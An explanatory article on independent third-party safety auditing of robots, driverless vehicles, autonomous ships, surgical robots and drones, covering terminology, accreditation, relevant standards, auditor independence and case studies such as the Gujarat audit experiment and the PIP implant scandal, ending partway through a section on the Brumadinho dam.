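# Third-party safety auditing of robots and autonomous systems

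## What an independent safety audit is

An independent safety audit is an examination of a machine, or of the company responsible for it, by a body that neither made the machine nor uses it. The auditor gathers evidence and reports how far the machine or company meets a set of written requirements. For robots and driverless vehicles, these requirements vary widely, from limits on how hard a robot arm can press on a person's hand to rules for how a company handles crash reports. Buyers, regulators, insurers and the public want such audits because they mostly cannot check the machine themselves, and the maker has an interest in a favorable result.

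Companies use the word "audit" for anything from a short review of documents to months of work on site. Most of the stricter vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a set of definitions from two international standards organisations. It defines its umbrella term, conformity assessment, as any procedure that shows whether something meets stated requirements.

### Testing, inspection, audit and certification

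Testing means determining one or more of a robot's characteristics by a set procedure. For example, a laboratory might drive a wheeled robot that carries warehouse shelves at an obstacle thirty times and measure how far it travels before it stops. The result is a measurement, though the laboratory may add an opinion on whether the figure is good enough.

Inspection means examining the robot and deciding whether it meets a requirement. Some requirements are detailed, such as an emergency stop button on each side, and the inspector can check them by looking. Others are general, such as a warning light that people can see easily, and require the inspector's professional judgement.

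An audit is a process of gathering information and judging objectively how far the robot, or the organisation behind it, meets requirements that the parties agreed beforehand. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) add that the process must be systematic, independent and documented. An auditor might read the maker's fault records, interview its engineers and compare both with the maker's written procedures. The auditor records any unmet requirement as a nonconformity. Auditors have limited time and money, so they generally work from samples. If the maker has 4,000 records of software changes and the auditor opens 60 and finds no problems, any conclusion about the other 3,940 is an inference.

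Inspection and audit overlap. People tend to speak of inspecting things and auditing organisations, but ISO/IEC also list products among the things that can be audited.

Certification, which may follow an audit, is a formal statement by an outside body that the robot or the company meets the requirements. If the maker issues the statement itself, it is called a declaration. Accreditation is a similar statement about the auditor's competence and impartiality. A certificate usually carries conditions and an expiry date, and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw it. A certificate alone does not give the buyer a legal guarantee.

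"Assessment" is the loosest of these words. ISO/IEC use it for the audits that lead to accreditation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models, uses it for any activity that evaluates a system or checks a claim about it, including audits. In that broad sense, a stopping test, an inspection and an audit are all assessments.

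The ISO/IEC vocabulary also distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about the past is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. An auditor can verify that the robot stopped within 0.75 metres in thirty trials. But warehouse workers care about the claim that it will stop in time in their warehouse next year, which an auditor can only validate.

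### First, second and third parties

First-party review is when the robot's maker checks its own product or hires a consultant to do so under its control. Before buying, the warehouse might send its own safety engineer to the maker's plant, or an outside firm acting on its behalf and under its control. Either would be second-party review, because the warehouse has a user's interest in the robot. Third-party review requires a body that is independent of the robot's provider and has no user interest in the robot.

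ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, so an audit by an outside firm is not necessarily independent. Paying an auditor does not count as control under this definition, but an auditor that depends on one client's fees may come under similar pressure.

Standards differ on whether government regulators are second or third parties. ISO's auditing guidelines classify statutory and regulatory audits as third-party audits, but the ISO/IEC vocabulary counts regulators that protect consumers among the bodies representing users, which makes them second parties. The difference matters little because a government inspector is free of the maker's control either way.

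The labels also depend on what is being examined. If it is how the warehouse runs its robots, the warehouse becomes the first party, and a check by its own safety engineer is a self-check. A body independent of both maker and user is a third party whether the robots or their operation is being examined, which is a good reason to require both kinds of independence before calling an audit third-party.

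### Four objects of an audit

An auditor can examine the organisation's processes, the design, the behaviour of the finished machine, or its operation at one site. Each requires different evidence, and a pass on one is a poor guide to whether the others would pass.

An audit of processes covers how a company looks for hazards, approves software changes, trains staff and responds to accidents. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) examines one standard of this type, ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. The paper points out that conforming to the standard does not validate the safety of the machines the organisation runs. It also tests a finer scoring method on an invented management system for an autonomous fleet. Of the individual audit results, 89.9% conformed to the standard, but only 34.3% of the conforming ones reached the method's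 "high assurance" category. Under other definitions of that category, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. Because the system is invented and the scale is the researchers' own, these figures can't be used to predict how real robot companies would do, but they show how much variation a single verdict of "conforms" can hide. Even the finer score rates only evidence about management and includes no measurement of a machine.

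An audit of the design examines circuits, software and the reasoning behind them. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a small robot, an AgileX Scout Mini, that carries out inspections in a nuclear environment. It has one subsystem for routine work and a separate safety system to oversee it. The paper turns one safety requirement into a formal property and verifies the safety function against it. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every case in a model, which no series of trials can do. But it covers only written requirements, and its results apply to the robot only as far as the model matches the hardware.

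Auditing a robot's behaviour requires measurement. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), experts from an official German safety institution oversaw the safety evaluation, which covered safety distances, response time, and potential impact forces when robots work alongside people.

A robot's safety at a site depends partly on the floor, layout, lighting and people there, so evidence from elsewhere does not automatically apply. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) includes a case study on industrial robots working with people, which still lacked a way to apply its benchmark results in real factories, and one on mining, which still needed stronger evidence for harsh conditions underground. Cars raise a similar problem. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that a vehicle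 may be technically able to drive while its owner does not know how to operate the system safely.

An invented case shows how the results can differ. A warehouse robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and brakes when its laser scanner detects anything within 1 metre. It takes 0.2 seconds to react and covers 0.3 metres in that time. On the dry concrete of the test hall, it then slows at 2.5 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 0.45 metres. The robot therefore stops after 0.75 metres, 0.25 metres short of a person detected at 1 metre. The auditor passes its behaviour. The auditor also passes the design, because the robot brakes if the scanner fails, and finds the maker's change records in order.

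The warehouse then puts the robot to work in a cold store, where condensation makes the floor slippery and reduces the robot's deceleration to 1 metre per second squared. The robot now needs about 1.43 metres to stop, so it hits a person standing 1 metre away at roughly 0.9 metres per second. The site fails its audit even though the machine hasn't changed. The site can fix the problem by limiting the robot's speed in that aisle to 1 metre per second, which shortens its stopping distance to 0.7 metres.

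A maker's processes can also fail while its machines are still behaving perfectly. A second warehouse has dry floors and well-trained staff, and its robots have never touched anyone. An auditor visits the robots' maker and finds that it released last month's software without the hazard review its own rules require.

### What is special about physical machines

Robots can cause bodily harm that, unlike a mistaken bank payment, cannot be reversed, and it often happens faster than a supervisor can act. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. According to Surve and colleagues, the taxi stopped, then began a programmed move to the roadside with the pedestrian still underneath. Remote staff could not intervene before the manoeuvre ended.

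Machine safety has long treated a stop as the end of the danger. That is usually right for a fixed industrial press, but in the Cruise crash the further harm came from the pullover after the stop, a manoeuvre that would make sense after many other collisions. Stopping can also make matters worse, as when a driverless car stops on a railway crossing, and a two-legged robot needs power just to stay upright. The problem is still being studied for humanoids. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found recent work on controllers that cope with falls and hardware failures, but also found that safety standards lag behind the technology. An audit that checks only whether a machine stops is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out what the machine does next.

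A machine's surroundings are part of the risk. According to *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap* (Hsu, 2026), existing robot safety frameworks assume predictable systems in controlled settings, while newer machines make decisions in places that haven't been set up for them. Public roads are a clear example of an uncontrolled setting. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, wrote to developers of driverless vehicles urging them to handle traffic stops and emergency scenes better (ASA, *NHTSA Urges Automated Driving System Developers to Improve Law Enforcement Interactions*).

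An audit can go out of date when a robot's software changes after the sale. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit conclusions about AI models can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. For robots, the speed probably varies a good deal. If a robot's emergency stop runs on its own fixed circuit, that part of the audit should go out of date slowly. If the robot relies on updatable software to recognise people, the auditor's conclusion applies only to the version audited. The usual remedy is to repeat the assessment at intervals to keep the certificate valid, which ISO/IEC calls surveillance.

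### Four terms that recur

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It sets out a main claim, such as "this robot does not injure people in the aisles", the narrower claims that support it, and the tests, proofs and records that support those. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes such arguments as documents that evolve with the system, and notes that updating the evidence is laborious and prone to error.

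A safety management system (SMS) is the set of policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to find and control safety risks. The United Nations rules for driverless vehicles adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to have an audited SMS for the whole life of their driving systems, UN News (2026) reports. The rules rely more on the SMS, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, according to the meeting notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

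The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which a system is designed to work. If the warehouse robot's ODD is "dry, level indoor floors", the cold store is outside it, so the good result from the test hall does not apply there.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective functions working correctly, including when components fail. For the warehouse robot, it covers the scanner, the brakes and what happens if the scanner stops detecting objects. It does not cover a sharp corner on the shelf, because that can cut someone even when every component works as it should.

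### Four questions to ask of any audit claim

A named body should carry out the audit, and the reader should be able to find out whether the system's maker or user controls that body.

Auditors need a specific standard to assess against, because "safe" is not a requirement that anyone can audit. A usable description of an audit specifies the standard and its edition, what the auditor examined (processes, design, behaviour or a site), and the operational design domain (ODD) and software version covered.

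How much an auditor can learn depends on access. An auditor who has read only the policies that a company chose to send knows less than one who picked the records, interviewed the engineers and watched the machine at work. Brundage and colleagues propose grading AI audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the highest grade, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

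The full audit report may go only to the company that commissioned it, while the public gets a certificate or press release that leaves out the nonconformities. For example, the testing company TÜV SÜD audited the safety case programme of Waymo, the driverless taxi company, against an industry best-practice guide and the standard ISO 15026-2. TÜV SÜD reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff. Waymo announced the audit to the public in a blog post that did not include the audit report.

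## Who carries out audits and who accredits them

TÜV SÜD, which audited Waymo's safety case programme, is one of several separate German companies that share the TÜV name. They grew out of nineteenth-century associations that inspected steam boilers, and they now test products, inspect sites and certify companies for a fee. UL Solutions, based in the United States, does similar work, and exida, a smaller firm, concentrates on functional safety. These companies are strongest on parts that fail in ways engineers already know, such as brakes, relays and laser scanners, and on the written procedures behind them.

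A commercial certifier has no power over a robot's maker. It can examine only what its contract allows, and its certificate has value only because buyers, insurers or regulators accept it. Governments can give a certifier more authority by assigning it a legal role.

In the EU, a member state can designate a firm as a notified body under a particular product law. Where that law requires a notified body's certificate, the maker can't sell the product without it. The designation covers only named tasks. For machinery, the European Commission publishes a list of notified bodies and the assessment activities each may carry out, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* (2025), a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency. A technical service tests or assesses vehicles for an approval authority, which then decides whether to approve them. One company often holds several roles. TÜV SÜD,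 for example, is both a notified body for medical devices and a commercial certifier.

### Auditors without a legal role

Specialist safety-case assessors judge arguments, looking for hazards that nobody listed and claims that the test results don't support. The best-known example is Edge Case Research, a Pittsburgh company that works on automated driving. Its authority rests on its reputation and its contracts, and it also sells engineering help. Gatik, a driverless trucking company, presented Edge Case Research and TÜV SÜD as the independent third parties that would examine its safety case. But Edge Case had already assigned staff to support Gatik's safety strategy in development, testing and engineering, according to Transport Topics' *Gatik AI Partners With Experts for Autonomous Safety Audit*. TÜV SÜD was to do the auditing. A firm's opinion of a safety case it helped to build can hardly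 be called a third-party audit, although the firm may know the case better than anyone.

University test facilities, such as the University of Michigan's Mcity track, measure how a vehicle behaves and can repeat a manoeuvre under controlled conditions, but they have no say in whether the vehicle may be sold. Some university groups also help write the rules. WMG, part of the University of Warwick, proposed wording for the draft UN guidance on driverless vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

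Forensic engineering firms investigate after an accident. Cruise hired one, Exponent, after its October 2023 crash. These firms reconstruct a single event from logs, video and damage, so they can explain that crash well but reveal much less about the rest of the fleet. They rely on their client for access, whereas a government crash investigator can demand records.

### The accreditation chain

Anyone can call themselves an auditor, so the usual way to check a firm's competence is to see whether it is accredited. The body that accredits the firm is itself assessed by other organizations.

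Suppose a German robot maker wants a certificate for its quality procedures. It hires a certification company accredited by DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body. DAkkS assessors have read the certification company's procedures, checked its auditors' qualifications and sat in on some of its audits. DAkkS has specified in writing which standards and activities the accreditation covers, and it rechecks the company periodically. The certification company audits the robot maker and, if satisfied, issues a certificate bearing the accreditation mark. EU law allows each member state only one national accreditation body and bars that body from competing with the firms it accredits.

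Accreditation bodies in other countries evaluate DAkkS in turn, which gives a buyer in Korea some reason to trust a German certificate. UKAS, the British accreditation body, describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". ILAC used to run this mutual recognition for laboratories and inspection bodies, and IAF ran it for certifiers. They merged on 1 January 2026 into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), which has its own recognition arrangement.

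No organization above the certification company routinely examines the robot maker directly. DAkkS checks that the certifier's staff are qualified and follow sound procedures. If they reach a wrong conclusion about a factory, DAkkS will probably find out only if there is a complaint or an accident, or if it happened to observe that audit. Accreditation is also optional for much of this work. In a proposal for the draft UN guidance, listed at GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission names the laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025 as relevant to tests of driverless vehicles but says that neither manufacturers nor outside testers need accreditation to it.

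### What the four main standards demand

A new edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, appeared on 27 March 2026, and accredited inspection bodies have three years to move to it, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), by the Australian accreditation body NATA, goes through the new edition clause by clause. Inspectors must know how the product is made and used, what defects can develop, and how much a given deviation matters. New inspectors work under a mentor, and a competent colleague must watch each inspector at work unless other evidence shows that the inspector is still competent.

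The inspection body must keep looking for threats to its impartiality, including its staff's personal relationships, and show how it removes or reduces them. It can't pay inspectors in a way that influences results. Under the new edition, it must also estimate what its mistakes could cost and hold enough insurance or reserves to cover them.

The previous edition of ISO/IEC 17020 sorted inspection bodies by independence into Types A, B and C. The new edition has only Type A and Type non-A (ISO, 2026). Type A is for third parties. NATA notes that one body can meet different independence requirements for different activities, so a warehouse that wants a third-party inspection of its robots should ask whether the body is Type A for that job.

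ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2015) covers the competence, consistency and impartiality of firms that certify management systems, such as a robot maker's procedures for approving software changes. The certifier must match its auditors to the client's line of business, and someone outside the audit team must decide whether to certify. The certifier must not advise clients on building the systems it certifies. A certificate normally runs for three years, during which the certifier visits the client at least once a year.

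For laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025 is mostly about whether measurements can be trusted. A laboratory has to validate its methods, trace its measurements to recognised units and estimate the uncertainty of its results. If it reports that a warehouse robot stops in 0.75 metres, it should know whether the uncertainty is two centimetres or twenty. It must also protect its impartiality, but the robot's maker may own it, so an accredited test result can be a first-party result. This is easy to miss on a data sheet.

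Product certifiers work under ISO/IEC 17065, which sets requirements for competence, consistent operation and impartiality, according to BSI's *Conformity assessment requirements for bodies certifying products, processes and services*. The certifier may not design, make, install or maintain the products it certifies, and whoever evaluates a product can't also decide whether to certify it. The edition in use dates from 2012. A revision had reached final draft by late August 2026, and DIN (2026), the German standards institute, took comments on it until 28 October.

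### Accredited for guards, but not for machine learning

Accreditations and product certificates both cover a written scope, which deserves a careful reading. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a product certificate must identify the product, the certification scheme and the dated standards that the certifier applied, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Scope of certification*.

A robot arm in a warehouse sorts parcels behind a fence. Opening a gate on one side of the fence cuts the power. The other side has a gap for parcels, where a camera and a neural network monitor for people and stop the arm if someone leans in. The warehouse hires an inspection body with ISO/IEC 17020 accreditation for machine guarding. Its inspectors measure the fence's height, its distance from the arm and how long the arm takes to stop after the gate opens. These measurements are within the scope of the body's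 accreditation, and its report on them deserves trust.

An inspector can be excellent at assessing fences without knowing how to assess a neural network that detects people. If the inspector leans in twenty times, a network that misses one person in ten would still stop the arm every time in about 12% of such tests. That figure assumes the trials resemble real work, but a worker who crouches, or whose torso is hidden behind a large box, may look nothing like the inspector. To judge the network, someone would have to examine the training images, measure how often it misses people in different postures and light, and find out what happens when the maker retrains it.

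The inspectors may still offer an opinion on the camera, but their accreditation does not cover that opinion. They should state this clearly in the report, because a reader who sees the accreditation mark on the cover can easily assume that it applies to every page.

Neither the new ISO/IEC 17020 nor ISO/IEC 42006 appears to close this gap. The clause on artificial intelligence that NATA reproduces from ISO/IEC 17020 concerns tools that inspectors use, such as software that analyses photographs, rather than a neural network inside the machine. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, according to its scope (ISO, 2024). Accreditation under it covers audits of the maker's management, so it doesn't extend to whether the camera detects a crouching worker.

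An auditor that lacks some of the necessary expertise can bring in a second organisation. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia in such cases for audits of AI companies. The same approach would work for robots and autonomous systems, provided the final report makes clear which organisation judged what.

### Ships

Classification societies began in the eighteenth century, when insurers wanted to know a ship's condition before covering it. They still publish technical rules and survey ships against them, and many also inspect ships on behalf of flag states, the countries where ships are registered.

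The *Code for Recognized Organizations (RO Code)* (2013), from IMO, the UN agency for shipping, sets the terms for this delegation. A flag state may not authorise a society to do work beyond the society's capabilities. The society and its surveyors may not have designed, built, supplied or owned the item they certify, and the society can't depend substantially on one company for revenue. It must publish the status of the ships it has certified. Quality controls under the Code include following a single job from end to end and watching the surveyor at work, a more direct check than reading files.

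Autonomous ships are now entering this system. The IMO adopted a safety code for them in May 2026. The code applies to cargo ships, took effect on 1 July and is voluntary for countries, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026). Its benchmark is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship.

Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), approval has five steps: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. The flag state or a society it recognises issues the ship's safety certificate. A shore centre that operates ships remotely needs a separate certificate for each ship. Only the flag state's administration issues the provisional certificates that let a ship sail during testing, and it limits them to a set period and area.

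Under the code, surveys take place every year, and another should follow any major modification, which can include a software update that may affect the system's compatibility, security or stability. A change in how people run the ship can also reopen the approval. For example, if an operator ashore has approval to control one ship and the company adds a second, the flag state may need to review its original assumptions. Few arrangements for land robots are as explicit about what should trigger a new assessment.

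The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version of the code by 1 July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee also ran out of time to plan the trial period meant to inform the mandatory code, and postponed the planning to its December 2026 session.

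Private classification societies were writing rules for autonomous ships, and judging ships against them, before governments had agreed on a code. In April 2026 the Japanese society ClassNK gave the container ship Genbu a notation for its autonomous navigation system, the first for a ship on medium- to long-distance coastal routes (ClassNK, 2026). The Norwegian society DNV has its own notations for autonomous ships, but acknowledges that flag and coastal states have the final say.

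### Surgical robots

EU law treats a surgical robot as a medical device, usually in class IIb, the second-highest of the main risk classes. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, which audits the maker's quality management system and examines the technical and clinical evidence. For most class IIb devices, the notified body may examine this evidence for a representative device from each group rather than for every model. After issuing the certificate, it visits the maker at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

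National authorities designate the notified bodies that certify devices. Experts from the Commission and other member states help assess each applicant, and the designation lists the kinds of device the body may assess. The notified body then issues certificates in its own name, valid for up to five years. In December 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the five-year limit with periodic reviews, a change that needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

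The certificate doesn't cover the hospital, so someone else has to check whether the surgical team has enough training on the robot.

### Drones

In Europe, the outside assessment a drone needs depends on the risk of the flight. Under a method called SORA, the operator works out how likely the drone is to hit people on the ground or other aircraft, and combines the two risks into a level from I to VI. The *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, sets out the evidence required for the drone's design under version 2.5 of the method, which the decision added to the EU's guidance. Up to level III, the evidence is mostly declarations by the designer. At level IV, the designer needs a design verification report from EASA. At levels V and VI, the drone needs a type certificate, as a passenger aircraft does.

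Each safety measure is graded by its robustness. A declaration is enough for a low-robustness measure, such as a simple procedure on a low-risk flight. For a high-robustness measure, the national authority or a third party must verify the evidence before the operator gets its authorisation. Some of the outside firms that authorities use only make recommendations, while others can be given the power to issue the authorisation.

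In slides on the method, EASA (2023) says that a "competent third party" assesses the evidence and that this party may be the authority itself. A drone operator can therefore truthfully report a third-party assessment that involved no private auditor.

EASA also removed the detailed cybersecurity requirements from the international version of SORA because it considered them disproportionate to the risk. It recommends a vulnerability assessment instead, particularly above level III. The design of a high-risk drone can therefore be closely examined while a cybersecurity review is only recommended.

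The three systems divide the work differently between private firms and the state. A classification society certifies ships on a government's behalf, a notified body issues its own certificates for surgical robots under government supervision, and EASA takes over reviewing drone designs once the risk is high enough. The drone model looks the most useful for robots that do very different jobs with similar hardware, because the level of scrutiny depends on the job. Its weakness is at the low-risk end, where an operator who underestimates the risk also gets less checking.

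### How many qualified assessors there are

Nobody seems to have published a count of people qualified to audit robots that rely on machine learning. The closest evidence, from other fields, suggests a shortage.

Medical devices are the clearest warning of what happens when auditors lack capacity. After the EU tightened its rules, notified bodies couldn't process all the applications in time, and in 2023 lawmakers extended the deadlines. Many older devices, including most in the same class as surgical robots, may now stay on the market until the end of 2028 if their makers meet certain conditions. Roughly fifty notified bodies serve the whole industry. Capacity is also a concern for autonomous ships. The IMO reports that its committee heard that the trial period should allow for the limited capacity of developing maritime nations.

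Brundage and colleagues consider expanding the auditing profession quickly without losing quality one of the most urgent challenges for audits of leading AI companies. They propose an accreditation programme with tiers and specialties, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees financial auditors in the United States. Robot auditing would compete for some of the same people. Good standards also limit how quickly the number of inspectors can grow, since trainees who must first work under a mentor need one with time to supervise them.

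### Who starts an audit

The law requires audits of surgical robots, the riskiest drones and some categories of machinery. The manufacturer can usually choose which designated assessor carries out the audit.

Customers can make a certificate a condition of purchase. A large warehouse company has the bargaining power to do this, but a small workshop generally accepts the documents that come with the robot. Brundage and colleagues want governments to use their buying power in this way for AI systems.

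Insurers started the practice in shipping, but there is less evidence that they drive audits of AI. The same paper recommends that governments settle whether existing policies cover AI risks. An insurer that doesn't know whether it covers a risk has little basis for demanding an audit of it.

Some companies commission audits themselves. Gatik promised not to run its trucks without a driver until outside experts had examined its safety case, while the US government's programme called only for a voluntary self-assessment. According to Transport Topics, the review was to cover hardware, software, testing, staff training, maintenance and how well emergency crews know the trucks. That is broader than many legal requirements. But a company that commissions its own audit also chooses the auditor and agrees the scope, and can usually change both.

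## Independence when the audited company pays

Most auditors of robots and driverless vehicles are paid by the companies they audit. ISO/IEC's definition of independence allows this because paying an auditor doesn't amount to controlling it, but a company can influence a finding without controlling the auditor.

An auditor is financially independent if its income doesn't depend on what it finds. It is organisationally independent if nobody at the audited company can direct its work, edit its report or affect its staff's careers. It is intellectually independent if it can reach its own judgement from its own evidence and isn't assessing work it helped to produce.

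An auditor can have one kind of independence without the others. A government inspector who accepts the maker's stopping tests without repeating any has financial independence but little intellectual independence. An engineer employed by the maker may know enough to see what is wrong with a robot, but may lose a promotion for putting it in writing.

### The argument against paid auditors

The usual argument is that an auditor's findings drift towards leniency because the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, who wants repeat business.

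Audited companies almost always hire their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, knew of no audit market where they don't. But a company can pay for a review without choosing the reviewer. EASA charges drone designers for its reviews, and a designer who dislikes the result can't take the drone to a rival agency. The fee alone gives the designer little leverage, because a company's leverage comes from being able to switch reviewers.

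How much an auditor wants to keep a client depends on how much of its revenue the client provides. A small firm that earns half its revenue from one robot maker would be badly hurt by losing it, while a large certifier would hardly notice. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Even an auditor that expects to work for a client only once may gain from being lenient, because other companies will hear of it.

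The drift to leniency also requires some room for judgement and a low risk of discovery. Suppose a client brings an auditor €200,000 a year in profit and would stay for five more years if the auditor were lenient. A lenient finding has a 2% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the auditor €20 million in damages and lost clients. The expected loss is €400,000, less than the €1 million in profit from keeping the client. If somebody re-examined one audit in five and always caught the problem, the expected loss would rise to at least €4 million, and leniency would no longer be profitable on average. These figures are invented, but they show why the chance of discovery can matter as much as the fee.

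Few auditors are likely to reason this coldly. The same paper cites work by Bazerman and colleagues suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. And some clients want a strict audit. A robot maker that fears lawsuits, for example, would want its auditor to find a faulty scanner before a worker is injured and sues.

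### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested the argument on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

The rules were strict on paper. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams had to be recertified every two years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. But a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, and plants paid about 24,000 for an audit. At that price, many auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

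The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers worked with the regulator and used a random draw to place 233 plants in a treatment group. The other 240 kept the old system. For the treatment plants, four things changed in 2009 and 2010:

- Each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers had assigned at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
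- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit visit. The paper calls these repeat measurements back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

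Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of control plants, which gave the researchers independent readings for both groups.

Under the old system, the audits were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of control plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, compared with 59% in the back-checks. They placed 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

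The treatment cut such false reports by about 80% but didn't end them. Auditors still placed 39% of plants in the treatment group in the band just below the particle limit, while the back-checks placed 14% there.

Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked in both the treatment and control groups at the same time. These firms reported more pollution at treatment plants than at control plants, so honest firms volunteering for the scheme can't explain the improvement. This result casts doubt on picking reputable auditors as a solution.

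About six months after the last audit visits, pollution at plants in the treatment group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few very dirty control plants raise the estimate, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed because the plants that cut pollution were the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, compared with under 10% of cases for slight violations.

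The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they could not isolate the effect of each one. Reported pollution in the treatment group rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect, but its timing was not randomised. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits.

### From smokestacks to robots

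The result should apply best to audits based on measurements, because a second laboratory can repeat a stopping test on a warehouse robot as easily as a college can take another water sample. A safety case is harder to back-check, since two careful reviewers may disagree about whether its argument is sound. Paying reviewers for agreement might only teach them to predict each other's conclusions.

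The effect would probably also be smaller, because accredited robot auditors start from a much better position than Gujarat's auditors, who were selling reports for less than the measurements cost. However, robot auditors have more room for judgement, which makes leniency harder to detect.

Better reports changed what the factories did because a regulator read them and could shut a plant down. If only the robot's maker reads an honest audit, no regulator can act on it. Duflo and colleagues also suggest that assignments longer than a year may work better where an auditor must first get to know the client. This surely applies to makers of driverless vehicles, whose products are complicated to learn.

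### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of medical-grade silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received them before the implants left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that audited PIP's quality system, announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before the auditors arrived.

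Courts have disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland should have caught this. A commercial court in Toulon ordered it to pay each woman in the case about $3,300. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that ruling in 2015, holding that the company had no duty to take samples or test implants already on the market. In 2018 France's highest civil court ordered a retrial (Hielard and Taix, 2018). The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021 but dismissed many of the claims, including those of all the women who received their implants before September 2006, according to TÜV Rheinland.

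In Germany, a court in Frankenthal found no breach of duty, and an appeal court agreed, according to CMS's *PIP-case* (2017). One patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, took her claim to the German Federal Court of Justice, which referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. In February 2017 the EU court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The title of Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) suggests that lawyers saw the ruling as favourable to notified bodies. Taylor Wessing (2017) was less sure, because national courts would still apply their own liability rules.

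The main fault was the audit's scope, because TÜV Rheinland audited a quality system and PIP's fraud was in the product. The auditor also lacked intellectual independence, since it relied on what PIP chose to show it. The fee may have made the auditor less curious, but these rulings depended on what a notified body has to do, and a better-paid auditor with the same duties could have missed the same gel. Buying a few implants from a distributor and sending them to a laboratory would have revealed far more. The equivalent for robots is to check that the machines on sale run the software the auditor examined.

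### TÜV SÜD and the Brumadinho dam

In January 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people. Vale, the mining company that owned the dam, had hired TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary to certify the dam's stability, and the subsidiary had declared it stable in June and September 2018.

Engineers express a dam's stability as a factor of safety, which is the forces holding it in place divided by the forces pushing it towards failure. TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09 for when load builds up faster than water can drain from the material. Minimums under rules and good practice range from 1.1 to 1.6, depending on the situation, according to the *Relatório Final* of Brazil's federal comptroller, the Controladoria-Geral da União.

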